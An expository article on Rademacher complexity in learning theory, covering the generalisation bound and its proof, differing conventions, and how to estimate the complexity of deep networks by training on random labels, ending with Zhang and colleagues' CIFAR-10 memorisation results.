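# Estimating the Rademacher complexity of deep networks by training on random labels

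## What Rademacher complexity measures and the bound it enters

Rademacher complexity is a measure, from statistical learning theory, of how flexible a family of prediction rules is. Take a set of data points and toss a fair coin for each, so that every point gets a label of plus or minus one that has nothing to do with the point itself. Then look for the rule in the family that agrees best with the tosses. The average of that best agreement, over all the ways the coins could fall, is the family's Rademacher complexity on those points. (The name comes from the jargon for a fair plus-or-minus-one coin, which is a Rademacher variable.)

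Labels assigned by coin toss contain nothing to learn. If a family of rules can fit almost any such labels, then finding a rule in it that fits the real labels is weak evidence that the rule will work on new data. A theorem quantifies this relationship. The definition of Rademacher complexity also suggests an experiment, which involves replacing the labels of a training set with random ones, retraining a neural network, and recording the training accuracy it reaches.

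### Training error, true error and the hypothesis class

Suppose the task is to sort inputs $x$ into two classes, with labels $y$ of $-1$ or $+1$. The training set $S$ holds $n$ examples, each an independent draw from the same unknown distribution. For a function $h$ that assigns a label to every input, the training error is the fraction of the training set that $h$ gets wrong, and the true error is the probability that $h$ gets a fresh example wrong:

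$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[h(x_i)\neq y_i],\qquad \mathrm{err}(h)=\Pr[h(x)\neq y].$$

We cannot observe the true error directly, but test error, the error on examples kept out of training, estimates it well when the test set is large. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error.

If a function is chosen before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between its training error and its true error. The training error is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ it is within about $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of its mean, the true error. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, that is 0.006. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, shows why the same argument fails for a function chosen by training. Each function has its own small set of samples on which its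 training error is misleading. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each set but doesn't determine which samples are in it. A learner that chooses its function after seeing the sample might therefore always choose one whose training error is misleading on that sample. For example, a lookup table that stores the training labels and guesses on all other inputs has zero training error on any sample, but its true error can be 50%.

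The solution is a guarantee that covers every function the learner could have chosen. A learning method's hypothesis class $H$ is the set of all functions it could output, fixed before the data are seen. For a neural network of a given architecture, $H$ contains one function for each setting of the weights. Uniform convergence means that, on all but a small fraction of possible training sets, training error is close to true error for every function in $H$ at once. If it holds, the guarantee applies to whichever function the learner picks, even though the learner picks it after seeing the data.

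Whether it holds depends on how rich $H$ is, and the number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of the functions $\mathrm{sgn}(\sin(ax))$ on the real line. They have only one parameter, $a$, but choosing it appropriately can reproduce any labelling of suitably placed points, because increasing $a$ makes the wave oscillate as fast as needed.

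### The definition, and a case small enough to do by hand

Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be independent fair signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The empirical Rademacher complexity of $H$ on the sample is

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

The supremum (sup) is the largest value over the class. Each term $\sigma_i h(x_i)$ is $+1$ where the function agrees with the random label and $-1$ where it disagrees, so the normalised sum is twice the accuracy minus one. A function with 50% accuracy on the random labels scores 0, one with 75% scores 0.5, and a perfect match scores 1. The formula uses the inputs $x_i$ but not their true labels $y_i$.

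A one-directional threshold on a line labels every point to the left of some cut minus and every point to the right of it plus. There are infinitely many cuts, but on three distinct points they give only four of the eight patterns of signs that coin flips can produce.

| Random labels | A closest threshold pattern | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| − − − | − − − | 1 |
| − − + | − − + | 1 |
| − + + | − + + | 1 |
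| + + + | + + + | 1 |
| + + − | + + + | 1/3 |
| + − + | + + + | 1/3 |
| + − − | − − − | 1/3 |
| − + − | − − − | 1/3 |

Thresholds match four of the eight labellings exactly, a correlation of $1$. On each of the other four, the best threshold matches two of the three points, a correlation of $(2-1)/3=1/3$. The average is $(4\cdot 1+4\cdot\tfrac13)/8=2/3$.

That is high for such a simple class because there are only three points. As $n$ grows, how well the best threshold matches random labels depends on how far a random walk strays from its start. That distance is of order $\sqrt n$, so after division by $n$ the complexity is roughly $1.6/\sqrt n$, or about 0.007 on 50,000 points. Boyd-Graber notes in the lecture slides *Classification* that the extremes are 0, for a class with a single function, and 1, for a class that realises every labelling.

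*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) makes the link with generalisation easier to see by treating the signs as a random split of the sample, in which points with a plus form a pretend training set and points with a minus form a pretend test set. If the signs multiply errors instead of predictions, the complexity is the average, over splits, of the largest difference in total error between the two sets for any function in the class, divided by $n$. When this value is large, the class contains, for most splits, some function with low error on one set and high error on the other.

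The random signs were first used as a device in proofs. In *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, which first appeared in 2000, Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2008) credit Koltchinskii with proposing to compute Rademacher complexity on actual data and use it as a penalty on rich classes. They also mention a comparison by Lozano in which this penalty did better than cross-validation and an older worst-case penalty at choosing among models built from intervals.

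### The bound

For functions with values $\pm1$, the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* proves the following. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\le\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h)+\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Everything on the right-hand side is, at least in principle, computable from the training set. The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, and it is small when $n$ is large. With $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is $3\sqrt{3.69/100{,}000}\approx0.018$. Reducing the failure probability $\delta$ to one in a million only doubles the term, to 0.036. With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, it is 0.13.

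So on a training set of ordinary size the complexity decides whether the guarantee is worth anything. For the threshold class on 50,000 points, true error exceeds training error by at most $0.007+0.018$, or 2.5 percentage points, which is a useful thing to know. Now take a richer class and a function in it with zero training error. Guessing on two equally common classes gives 50% error, so the bound beats guessing only if

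$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(H)<0.5-0.018\approx0.48.$$

The best function's accuracy on random labels must average less than about 74%, since $(1+0.48)/2=0.74$. If the training error is 10% instead of zero, the limits drop to 0.38 for the complexity and 69% for the random-label accuracy.

A guarantee no better than guessing is called vacuous. Nagarajan's example is the classical bound of order $\sqrt{p/n}$ on the gap, where $p$ is the number of parameters. Once $p$ reaches $n$, the bound allows a gap of 1, which no classifier could exceed. The Rademacher bound is also vacuous when the class is rich enough. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) expected a complexity near 1 for many deep networks because the networks they trained fitted random labels.

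A vacuous bound is still true, but the actual error may be far below it. Even when a class has complexity 1, a learner can pick a function from it that makes almost no mistakes on new data. The inequality implies that the gap is small when complexity is low, but not that the gap is large when complexity is high.

The bound also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new cases, and that $H$ is fixed before anyone looks at the data. If someone trains a network, notices that its weights are small, and then defines $H$ as the class of networks with weights that small, they have used the data to choose $H$, and the theorem as stated no longer applies.

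### Why the bound holds

The proof is short, and each step explains a feature of the result. Write $\ell_i(h)$ for the error of $h$ on example $i$, equal to 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and let

$$\Phi(S)=\sup_{h\in H}\big(\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h)\big)$$

be the worst gap in the class. The aim is to show that $\Phi(S)$ is small on average, and then that it rarely strays far above its average.

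**The ghost sample.** The true error is awkward because it refers to an unknown distribution. So imagine a second sample $S'$ of $n$ fresh examples, which nobody ever has to collect. The average of $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{S'}(h)$ over all possible $S'$ is exactly $\mathrm{err}(h)$. Hence

$$\mathbb E_S[\Phi(S)]\le\mathbb E_{S,S'}\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell'_i(h)-\ell_i(h)\big)\right],$$

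where $\ell'_i$ is the error on the $i$-th ghost example. The inequality holds because the right-hand side lets one choose the worst $h$ after seeing both samples, and a later choice can only make the difference larger.

The $i$-th real example and the $i$-th ghost example come from the same distribution, so exchanging them leaves the expectation unchanged, though it flips the sign of the $i$-th term. We can therefore toss a coin to choose a sign $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ for each pair and swap the two examples when $\sigma_i = -1$. This multiplies the $i$-th difference by $\sigma_i$ without changing the expectation, and these random signs serve as the random labels.

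**Separating the samples.** The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The ghost half and the real half have the same distribution, and $-\sigma_i$ behaves just like $\sigma_i$, so the two halves contribute equally:

$$\mathbb E_S[\Phi(S)]\le 2\,\mathbb E_{S,\sigma}\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell_i(h)\right].$$

For labels of $\pm1$, the error can be written in terms of the prediction as $\ell_i(h)=\tfrac12\big(1-y_ih(x_i)\big)$. Multiplying by the random sign $\sigma_i$ gives a constant term that averages to zero and the term $-\tfrac12\sigma_iy_ih(x_i)$. Since $-\sigma_iy_i$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ whatever $y_i$ is, the true labels do not affect the average. The factor $\tfrac12$ cancels the earlier factor of 2, so the average worst gap is at most the average complexity, $\mathbb E_S[\Phi(S)]\le\mathbb E_S[\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(H)]$.

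**Concentration.** McDiarmid's inequality concerns any quantity that depends on $n$ independent inputs and moves by at most $c$ when one of them changes. Such a quantity exceeds its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2t^2/(nc^2))$. Changing one training example moves $\Phi$ by at most $1/n$, so except with probability $\delta/2$,

$$\Phi(S)\le\mathbb E_S[\Phi(S)]+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

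The same inequality lets us replace the average complexity with its value on the sample. Changing one input moves $\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(H)$ by up to $2/n$, because a prediction can go from $-1$ to $+1$, so the square-root term this adds is twice as large as the first. Adding the two terms gives the factor of 3 in the bound, and the two failure probabilities of $\delta/2$ add up to $\delta$.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine-checked version of this argument, including the swapping step and McDiarmid's inequality, in the proof language Lean. Its high-probability theorem uses the complexity averaged over samples, so the proof applies McDiarmid's inequality only once. The theorem also states the conditions under which a supremum over infinitely many functions is a valid random variable, which textbooks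 mostly assume.

### Conventions that cause mistakes

Definitions of Rademacher complexity vary. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, a standard reference, use a factor of $2/n$ instead of the $1/n$ above and take the absolute value of the sum before the supremum. Their complexity is about twice the one used here, and it enters their bound with a factor of $1/2$. Others multiply the signs by errors, as in the middle of the proof, and the complexity then enters the bound with a factor of $2$.

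| Definition | Signs multiply | Factor | Absolute value | Value on the three points | Multiplier in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used here, and by Zhang and colleagues | predictions | 1/n | no | 2/3 | 1 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | predictions | 2/n | yes | 5/3 | 1/2 |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | errors | 1/n | no | 1/3 | 2 |
| Zhao | errors | 1/n | yes | depends on the true labels | 2 |

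The second row is 5/3 rather than 4/3 because the absolute value makes a threshold that gets every random label wrong count as a perfect match. This raises two of the eight labellings (+ − − and + + −) from 1/3 to 1. If a class contains the negative of each of its functions, the absolute value changes nothing and the two definitions differ by a factor of exactly two. A class with a single function has complexity 0 under the definition used here, but on three points it has complexity 1 in Bartlett and Mendelson's version.

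The complexity of a class that fits every labelling shows which convention a paper follows. It is 1 here, 2 for Bartlett and Mendelson, and about 1/2 when the signs multiply errors. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues define the complexity on errors but say its expected value is "close to 1" for networks that fit random labels. Under their definition, it would be close to 1/2. The mistake is harmless because doubling 1/2 still gives a useless bound, but a reader who doubled the 1 would report a limit of 200% error.

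The last term of the bound depends on which version of the complexity is used. It is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, about 0.0055 in the running example, for the complexity averaged over samples, and the larger term with the factor of 3 for the empirical complexity. One formula in Nagarajan's thesis pairs the empirical complexity with the smaller term, so a bound copied from there needs the larger one instead.

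### Bounding the complexity by counting

Finding the supremum for one draw of signs means finding an empirical risk minimiser for those random labels, which is a function in the class with the lowest possible training error. This is computationally hard for some classes. Computing the exact average would take $2^n$ such searches, although a single draw is usually close enough when $n$ is large. Theorists often avoid the search and bound the complexity from above with a counting argument.

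If the functions in $H$ produce at most $N$ distinct patterns of labels on the sample, then

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(H)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}.$$

This holds because any one pattern is exponentially unlikely to agree with coin tosses much more often than chance. For a single pattern, let $Z$ be the sum $\sum_i\sigma_ih(x_i)$. For every $t>0$, the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most $e^{t^2n/2}$. If the maximum is taken over $N$ patterns, the average of $e^{t\max Z}$ is therefore at most $Ne^{t^2n/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb E[\max Z]\le \ln N/t+tn/2$. The choice $t=\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$ minimizes the right-hand side, giving $\sqrt{2n\ln N}$, and dividing by $n$ gives the bound.

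Because $N$ appears only inside a logarithm, the formula gives useful bounds even for quite large classes. Thresholds produce $n+1$ patterns on $n$ distinct points. For three points the formula gives 0.96, while the true value is 0.67. For 50,000 points it gives 0.021, which is about three times the true value but still small.

Even a very small neural network makes this bound vacuous. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that $d$ weights stored at 64 bits each can encode at most $2^{64d}$ functions, so $\ln N\le 64d\ln2$. With this value, 50,000 examples, zero training error and $\delta=0.05$, the guarantee becomes vacuous at 131 weights. This is a limit of the counting argument, which includes every function the weights could encode, even functions that agree on the whole sample.

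VC dimension, the older measure of capacity, is the size of the largest set of points on which the class realises every possible labelling. For one-directional thresholds it is 1. Because the points can be placed anywhere, VC dimension depends only on the class and reflects the worst placement. Empirical Rademacher complexity also depends on the inputs in the sample, so it can be small for that sample even when the VC dimension is large.

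## How to run the estimate

The definition of Rademacher complexity calls for the function that agrees best with random labels, and training a model on random labels is a way to look for one. The estimate therefore needs only an ordinary training script and a new set of labels. For a two-class problem the steps are:

1. Keep the $n$ training inputs as they are and set the true labels aside.
2. Toss a fair coin for each input to get a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and save these labels.
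3. Initialise the model from scratch and train it on the saved labels.
4. Measure its accuracy $a$ on the same inputs and the same saved labels.
5. Record $2a-1$, the random-label correlation.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new coin tosses and average the results.

The random labels must stay fixed throughout a run. If the script redraws them every epoch, the model has nothing to memorise, and its accuracy will stay near 50% however large it is. Accuracy should be measured on the original inputs after training ends, with dropout and data augmentation switched off. The running average that many training scripts print is unsuitable because it combines the outputs of many different functions, whereas the definition uses a single function for each set of labels.

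If several runs use the same random labels with different seeds or learning rates, the estimate should use the highest accuracy among them, because the definition of Rademacher complexity takes the best function for each labelling. Only results from different labellings should be averaged.

A class containing only "always plus" and "always minus" scores about $0.8/\sqrt n$, because random labels rarely split evenly. With 50,000 inputs that is 0.004, so a score of 0.004 is effectively zero. Duplicate inputs can keep the score below 1. If a fraction $q$ of the inputs come in identical pairs, about half of those pairs get opposite labels, which no function can fit. The highest possible average score is then $1-q/2$.

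The formula $2a-1$ applies to two classes. With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy, and the formula would return $-0.8$ rather than 0. Images from a ten-class data set can still be used if the network has a two-class output and the labels are assigned by coin toss, but the score then describes the two-class version of the network.

### Why it is enough to minimise training error

The correlation is twice the accuracy minus one, so the function with the lowest training error on the random labels also has the highest correlation. Any empirical risk minimiser will therefore find the supremum.

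Many descriptions of the test involve flipping the true labels at random instead of drawing new ones. Koltchinskii (2001), in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, multiplied the random signs by errors and showed that computing the resulting penalty means minimising training error on a "randomly relabeled" sample. The two versions are the same test because flipping each true label $y_i$ with probability one half gives $\sigma_iy_i$, which is a fair coin toss whatever $y_i$ is, as in the proof of the bound.

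A training set with "50% label noise" may not have fully random labels. If an experimenter replaces half of the labels in a two-class problem with random ones, about half of the replacements are correct, so about 75% of all the labels are still correct. A model can score well on that set by learning the real rule.

A training run may stop short of the minimum. Koltchinskii pointed out that often only an approximate solution is available, with unknown accuracy, and Bartlett and Mendelson warned that the optimisation is hard for the interesting classes. More recently, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls exact evaluation intractable in practical settings, and *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) treats empirical risk minimisation as the practical approximation. A run therefore gives a lower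 bound on the best correlation for its labels, so a low score may reflect incomplete optimisation rather than low complexity.

Koltchinskii avoided the problem by shrinking the class. The penalty then covers only a finite set of functions that the learner has produced along the way, so the best one is easy to find.

### How many draws

The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes the estimate as a costly Monte Carlo simulation, since every draw of labels needs its own training run. If each run reaches the supremum, though, one draw is nearly enough. Changing a single random label moves the best correlation by at most $2/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality applies, as it did in the proof of the bound. Theorem 11 of Bartlett and Mendelson is the result. In the convention used here, the best correlation for one sample and one draw of signs lies within

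$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the average complexity, except with probability $\delta$. (Their own statement has a factor of $2/n$ in the definition, which doubles the margin.) With $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ this gives $t=0.012$, or 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. With 10,000 examples it is 0.027, and with 1,000 it is 0.086.

Averaging over $k$ draws of the labels on the same inputs divides the margin of error by $\sqrt k$, if the target is the complexity on those inputs. Precision depends on the total number of random labels drawn, so fifty draws on 1,000 examples are as precise as one draw on 50,000.

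These margins are absolute, so they can be larger than the complexity itself. For the threshold class on 50,000 points, the complexity is about 0.007 and the margin is 0.012. One draw is enough to show that the complexity is tiny, but not to distinguish between two tiny values.

The result of one draw can go directly into a generalisation guarantee. Koltchinskii's inequality for this case adds $3\sqrt{1.5\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ to the training error and the penalty. In the running example this term is 0.028, compared with 0.018 in the bound that uses the exact average over all draws.

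The theorem applies only to the supremum. A trained network's accuracy can change by much more than $2/n$ when one label changes, because a small change in the data can alter the course of training. If a network does not reach 100% accuracy on random labels, the observed spread in its accuracy over several label draws and seeds estimates the noise better than the theorem does.

### Variants of the relabelling

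*Model selection using Rademacher Penalization* (Lozano, 2000) fits two functions per draw of random signs. It flips each true label with probability one half and finds the function that best fits the resulting labels, then reverses all of those labels and fits again. For each function, it multiplies the error on each true label by the sign that determined whether that label was flipped, averages the products, and takes the absolute value. The penalty is the larger of the two values.

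Lozano's definition requires the extra fit because it takes an absolute value. Most neural networks don't need it, because changing the sign of the last layer's weights and biases turns any function $h$ into $-h$. A network that fits one set of labels will therefore fit the reversed set equally well after this change. Lozano's penalty multiplies signs by errors, so it is about half the random-label correlation.

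**Maximal discrepancy** gets by with a single fit and no coin tosses. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi (2000), in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, split the sample into two halves and asked for the function whose errors on the two halves differ most. To find it, flip all the labels in one half, leave the other half alone, and train on everything. Suppose a function has error $L_1$ on the half to be flipped and $L_2$ on the other, both against the true labels. After the flip its error on the first half becomes $1-L_1$, so its error on the modified set is

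$$\frac{(1-L_1)+L_2}{2}=\frac{1-(L_1-L_2)}{2}.$$

Minimising the error on the modified set maximises $L_1-L_2$, and the maximal discrepancy is again $2a-1$, where $a$ is the accuracy on that set. The examples must be in random order before the split. If the file lists all the positive examples first and the classes are equally common, flipping the first half makes every label negative, and a constant function has perfect accuracy.

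Bartlett and colleagues also proposed averaging over random splits, which is the Monte Carlo form of the Rademacher estimate, and obtained somewhat better constants for it. When a learner chooses among model classes, the fixed part of their guarantee on excess error is $2.77/\sqrt n$ with the random splits and $4.70/\sqrt n$ with the single split. At 50,000 examples, these are 0.012 and 0.021.

**Label permutation** shuffles the true labels among the inputs, so the number of examples in each class does not change. Magdon-Ismail (2010), in *Permutation Complexity Bound on Out-Sample Error*, proved a generalisation bound for the resulting score, the permutation complexity. With equally common classes, this score is the same as the maximal discrepancy averaged over random splits. With unequal classes, it is biased upwards. If 90% of the labels are positive, the constant function "always plus"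 has 90% accuracy on every permutation and scores 0.8, even though it has no capacity. Magdon-Ismail leaves the correction open, but conjectures that subtracting the average label before taking the correlation would give a better bound.

Magdon-Ismail reports tests that favour permutation, in which the estimates were used to choose the number of neighbours for a nearest-neighbour classifier on nine real data sets. With ten model fits per estimate, the permutation estimate with a bias term removed came closer to the best choice than the Rademacher estimate did on all nine. On a breast-cancer set with 426 examples, its regret (the shortfall against the best choice in hindsight) was 0.33, compared with 0.50 for the Rademacher estimate. The advantage shrank on larger samples. Magdon-Ismail attributes it to shuffled labels keeping more of the true data distribution than labels chosen by coin toss.

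Permuting the labels gives a much weaker guarantee. The table gives the term that each guarantee adds to the training error and the complexity, for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence.

| Method | Labels to train on | Fits | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rademacher, exact average | coin tosses | many | 0.018 |
| Rademacher, one two-sided draw | flipped labels, then their reverse | 2 | 0.028 |
| Maximal discrepancy | one half true, one half flipped | 1 | 0.016 |
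| Permutation, exact average | true labels, shuffled | many | 0.090 |

The choice makes little difference for a large, balanced data set. Bartlett and Mendelson's Lemma 3 implies that, for a class containing the negative of each of its functions, the average maximal discrepancy and the average Rademacher complexity differ by at most $2\sqrt{2/n}$. This bound is 0.013 for 50,000 examples but 0.28 for 100, so the methods could give substantially different results on a small data set.

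Assigning labels by coin toss is the sensible default for a network, because the score then estimates the Rademacher complexity as defined and does not depend on the true labels. Maximal discrepancy is attractive when there is only enough computing time for one run.

### Tests with an exact minimum

To judge the penalty itself, you need a problem where the search for the best function always succeeds. Lozano took one from *A Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, in which Kearns and colleagues compared older ways of choosing a model's complexity. The inputs are points between 0 and 1, and the class $F_d$ contains every function that switches between the two labels at most $d$ times. A fast algorithm finds the exact minimum training error in each class, so a poor result can't be due to a failure of optimisation.

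Lozano's true function had 99 equally spaced switches, and 20% of the labels were wrong. Lozano used a sample of 50 to 2,000 points to choose the $d$ with the smallest sum of training error and Rademacher penalty, estimating the penalty from one draw of random signs. Lozano compared this method with Vapnik's guaranteed risk minimisation, whose penalty depends only on $d$, the sample size and the training error, and with cross-validation that held out 10% of the sample. Every result is an average over ten trials.

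The Rademacher penalty led to lower true error than Vapnik's method from 50 to about 1,300 points, and the two were nearly equal after that. It matched cross-validation up to about 900 points and did better with more. At 1,000 points, the Rademacher criterion was still lowest near the correct value of about 100 switches, while Vapnik's was lowest for a simpler class. For classes with up to about 200 switches, however, Vapnik's penalty was closer to the actual gap between true and training error.

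Lozano added the penalty once in these experiments, although the theory multiplies a penalty on errors by two. Fromont (2006), in *Model selection by bootstrap penalization for classification*, examined the choice of multiplier on similar interval problems, again with exact minimisation and with 100 simulations for each penalty. The labels were much noisier, following the true rule only 55% or 60% of the time. Fromont compared the penalty with the largest gap in the class and found that a multiplier of about 1 fitted in practice.

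In this report's convention, a multiplier of 1 corresponds to half the complexity, or $a-\tfrac12$. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019) justifies this value heuristically. A learner that fits pure noise has a true error of 50% and a training error of $1-a$, so its gap is $a-\tfrac12$, and one might expect real labels to cause no more overfitting than noise does. If $a$ is 80%, the gap can be as large as 60 points under the theorem, but at most 30 under the heuristic. The smaller number is reasonable for ranking models, but it is not a guarantee. In some of Fromont's experiments, the penalty with multiplier 1 was smaller than the largest gap.

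Fromont also replaced the coin tosses with random bootstrap weights. No version was best in every case. On a regular grid, coin tosses gave the lowest error for a complicated target with 64 pieces when there were fewer than 1,500 examples, while one of the bootstrap schemes was better for a simple target with four pieces.

*Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation* (Anguita, Ghio and colleagues, 2011) compares the two measures on linear classifiers. It starts with toy data in which every input is either $-1$ or $+1$, so only four classifiers exist and a computer can enumerate every labelling. The table leaves out the confidence term, which is the same for both measures.

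| Toy data | Examples | True error | Estimate from maximal discrepancy | Estimate from Rademacher complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes fully separate | 10 | 0% | 28.6% | 37.5% |
| Classes fully separate | 30 | 0% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| Classes fully overlapping | 10 | 50% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| Classes fully overlapping | 30 | 50% | 71.3% | 71.0% |

The Rademacher term is 37.5 points at ten examples in both cases because it doesn't depend on the true labels. Maximal discrepancy uses them, which helps when the classes separate cleanly and slightly hurts when they overlap.

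The same pattern appeared when Anguita and colleagues used the estimates to tune support vector machines on 10 to 100 real images, with 40 splits for the discrepancy and 100 draws for the complexity. On handwritten zeros and ones, which are almost linearly separable, training on 60 images gave a test error of 0.6% with maximal discrepancy and 0.9% with Rademacher complexity. On photographs with and without pedestrians, where the classes overlap heavily, training on 100 images gave test errors of 25.7% and 24.6%, respectively. These differences are small, and both measures overestimate the error badly even on the toy data. In these tests, the measures were good for choosing models but of little use for estimating their error.

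### Calibrating on a class with a known answer

Before trusting a score for a deep network, it is worth testing the labelling and scoring code on a class whose complexity is known. The threshold class from the previous section is the easiest to use. An exact search over cuts should give an average score of 2/3 on three points and about 0.007 on 50,000. This does not test the training code, because the search takes the place of training.

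Linear classifiers test the training as well. Let $h(x)=\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x)$ with $d$ adjustable weights. (An intercept counts as one more weight.) Cover's counting theorem from the 1960s gives the number of labellings such a classifier can produce on $n$ points in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent:

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

Dividing the number of labellings that can be fitted perfectly by $2^n$ gives the probability that a random labelling can be. This equals the probability of at most $d-1$ heads in $n-1$ coin tosses, which is exactly one half when $n=2d$. With $d=100$, a linear classifier can fit about 93% of labellings on 180 points, 50% on 200 points and fewer than 0.1% on 250 points.

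The complexity falls much more slowly than this probability, since a classifier that misses a few labels still has a high correlation with them. To find the complexity when $n$ exceeds $2d$, *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* uses the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets for computing the typical lowest energy of a system with random ingredients. The paper defines the energy of a weight vector as the number of labels it gets wrong, so the best classifier is the state of lowest energy. The method is not fully rigorous, and it applies here to Gaussian inputs when $n$ and $d$ are both large.

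The simplest version of the calculation reduces to an equation that a few lines of code can solve. With $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ for the distribution function and density of a standard normal variable, find the $u$ that satisfies

$$\Phi(u)-\tfrac12-u\,\varphi(u)=\frac dn .$$

The best random-label accuracy is then about $\Phi(u)$. This estimate is too high. When $n/d$ is large, it gives a complexity that falls like $(n/d)^{-1/3}$, while the correct rate is $(n/d)^{-1/2}$. A more elaborate calculation recovers the correct rate, and refining it further makes no visible difference to the curve.

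A second reference value is the training accuracy of a classifier that fits the $\pm1$ labels by ordinary least squares and predicts the sign of the fitted value. For large Gaussian samples, each fitted value is $d/n$ times the point's own label plus noise with variance $(d/n)(1-d/n)$, so the accuracy is $\Phi\big(1/\sqrt{n/d-1}\big)$.

| $n/d$ | Correlation of the best linear classifier | Correlation of least squares |
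|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 | at most about 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 10 | at most about 0.68 | 0.26 |

If the code reproduces the least-squares column, it is drawing and scoring its labels correctly. Logistic regression without regularisation should then reach 1 when $n$ is well below $2d$, because its training finds a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists. If it stops at 0.95, training was too short or the learning rate was wrong, and the same settings may also fail on a network. When $n$ exceeds $2d$, the exact minimum is hard to compute, so a shortfall is normal.

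The two columns differ greatly even though both describe the same class on the same labels. At $n=1.5d$ a perfect classifier exists, but least squares gets 8% of the labels wrong because it minimises squared error instead of the number of mistakes.

### What to report

The score of a network depends on the training recipe as well as on the architecture. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) contains a clear case. It concerns self-adaptive training, a method that gradually replaces the given labels with the model's own predictions. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, models trained this way did not fit random labels, although Zhang and colleagues had shown that ordinary training can. A reader who sees only the architecture and the score could not explain the difference. A usable report of the test therefore includes the following:

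- The number of inputs, any duplicates or augmentation, the way of drawing the labels (coin tosses, flips, a half-flip or a permutation), and the formula that turns accuracy into a score.
- The length of training in epochs or steps, the stopping rule, and whether accuracy on the random labels was still rising at the end.
- The tuning. Settings carried over from the true labels may suit random ones badly, so state which settings were tried on the random labels and how many.
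- Every regulariser and its strength, including weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and early stopping, preferably next to a run with all of them off.
- The number of seeds for each set of random labels, and whether the score uses the best seed or the average.
- The number of independent draws of labels, with the score for each.
- The training accuracy that the same recipe reaches on the true labels.
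- The score of the same code on a linear classifier with $n$ well below $2d$, where the right answer is 1.

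## What the test shows for deep networks

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues ran the test on standard image classifiers and found that the networks could memorise nearly all the random labels. The same networks classified new photographs well when trained on the true labels.

### The experiments

The smaller data set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues gave each image a label drawn uniformly at random from the ten classes and kept that label fixed throughout training. They trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and a variant of the small Inception without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers. They also trained two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks, one with a single hidden layer and the other with three. Each hidden layer had 512 units.

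Zhang and colleagues trained the networks using stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9. The learning rate started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others, and fell by 5% each epoch. They kept these settings when they switched from true to random labels. The results in the table are for training without weight decay or data augmentation.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
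|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception, no batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All five networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Changing only the labels therefore raised Inception's generalisation gap from 14 percentage points to 90.

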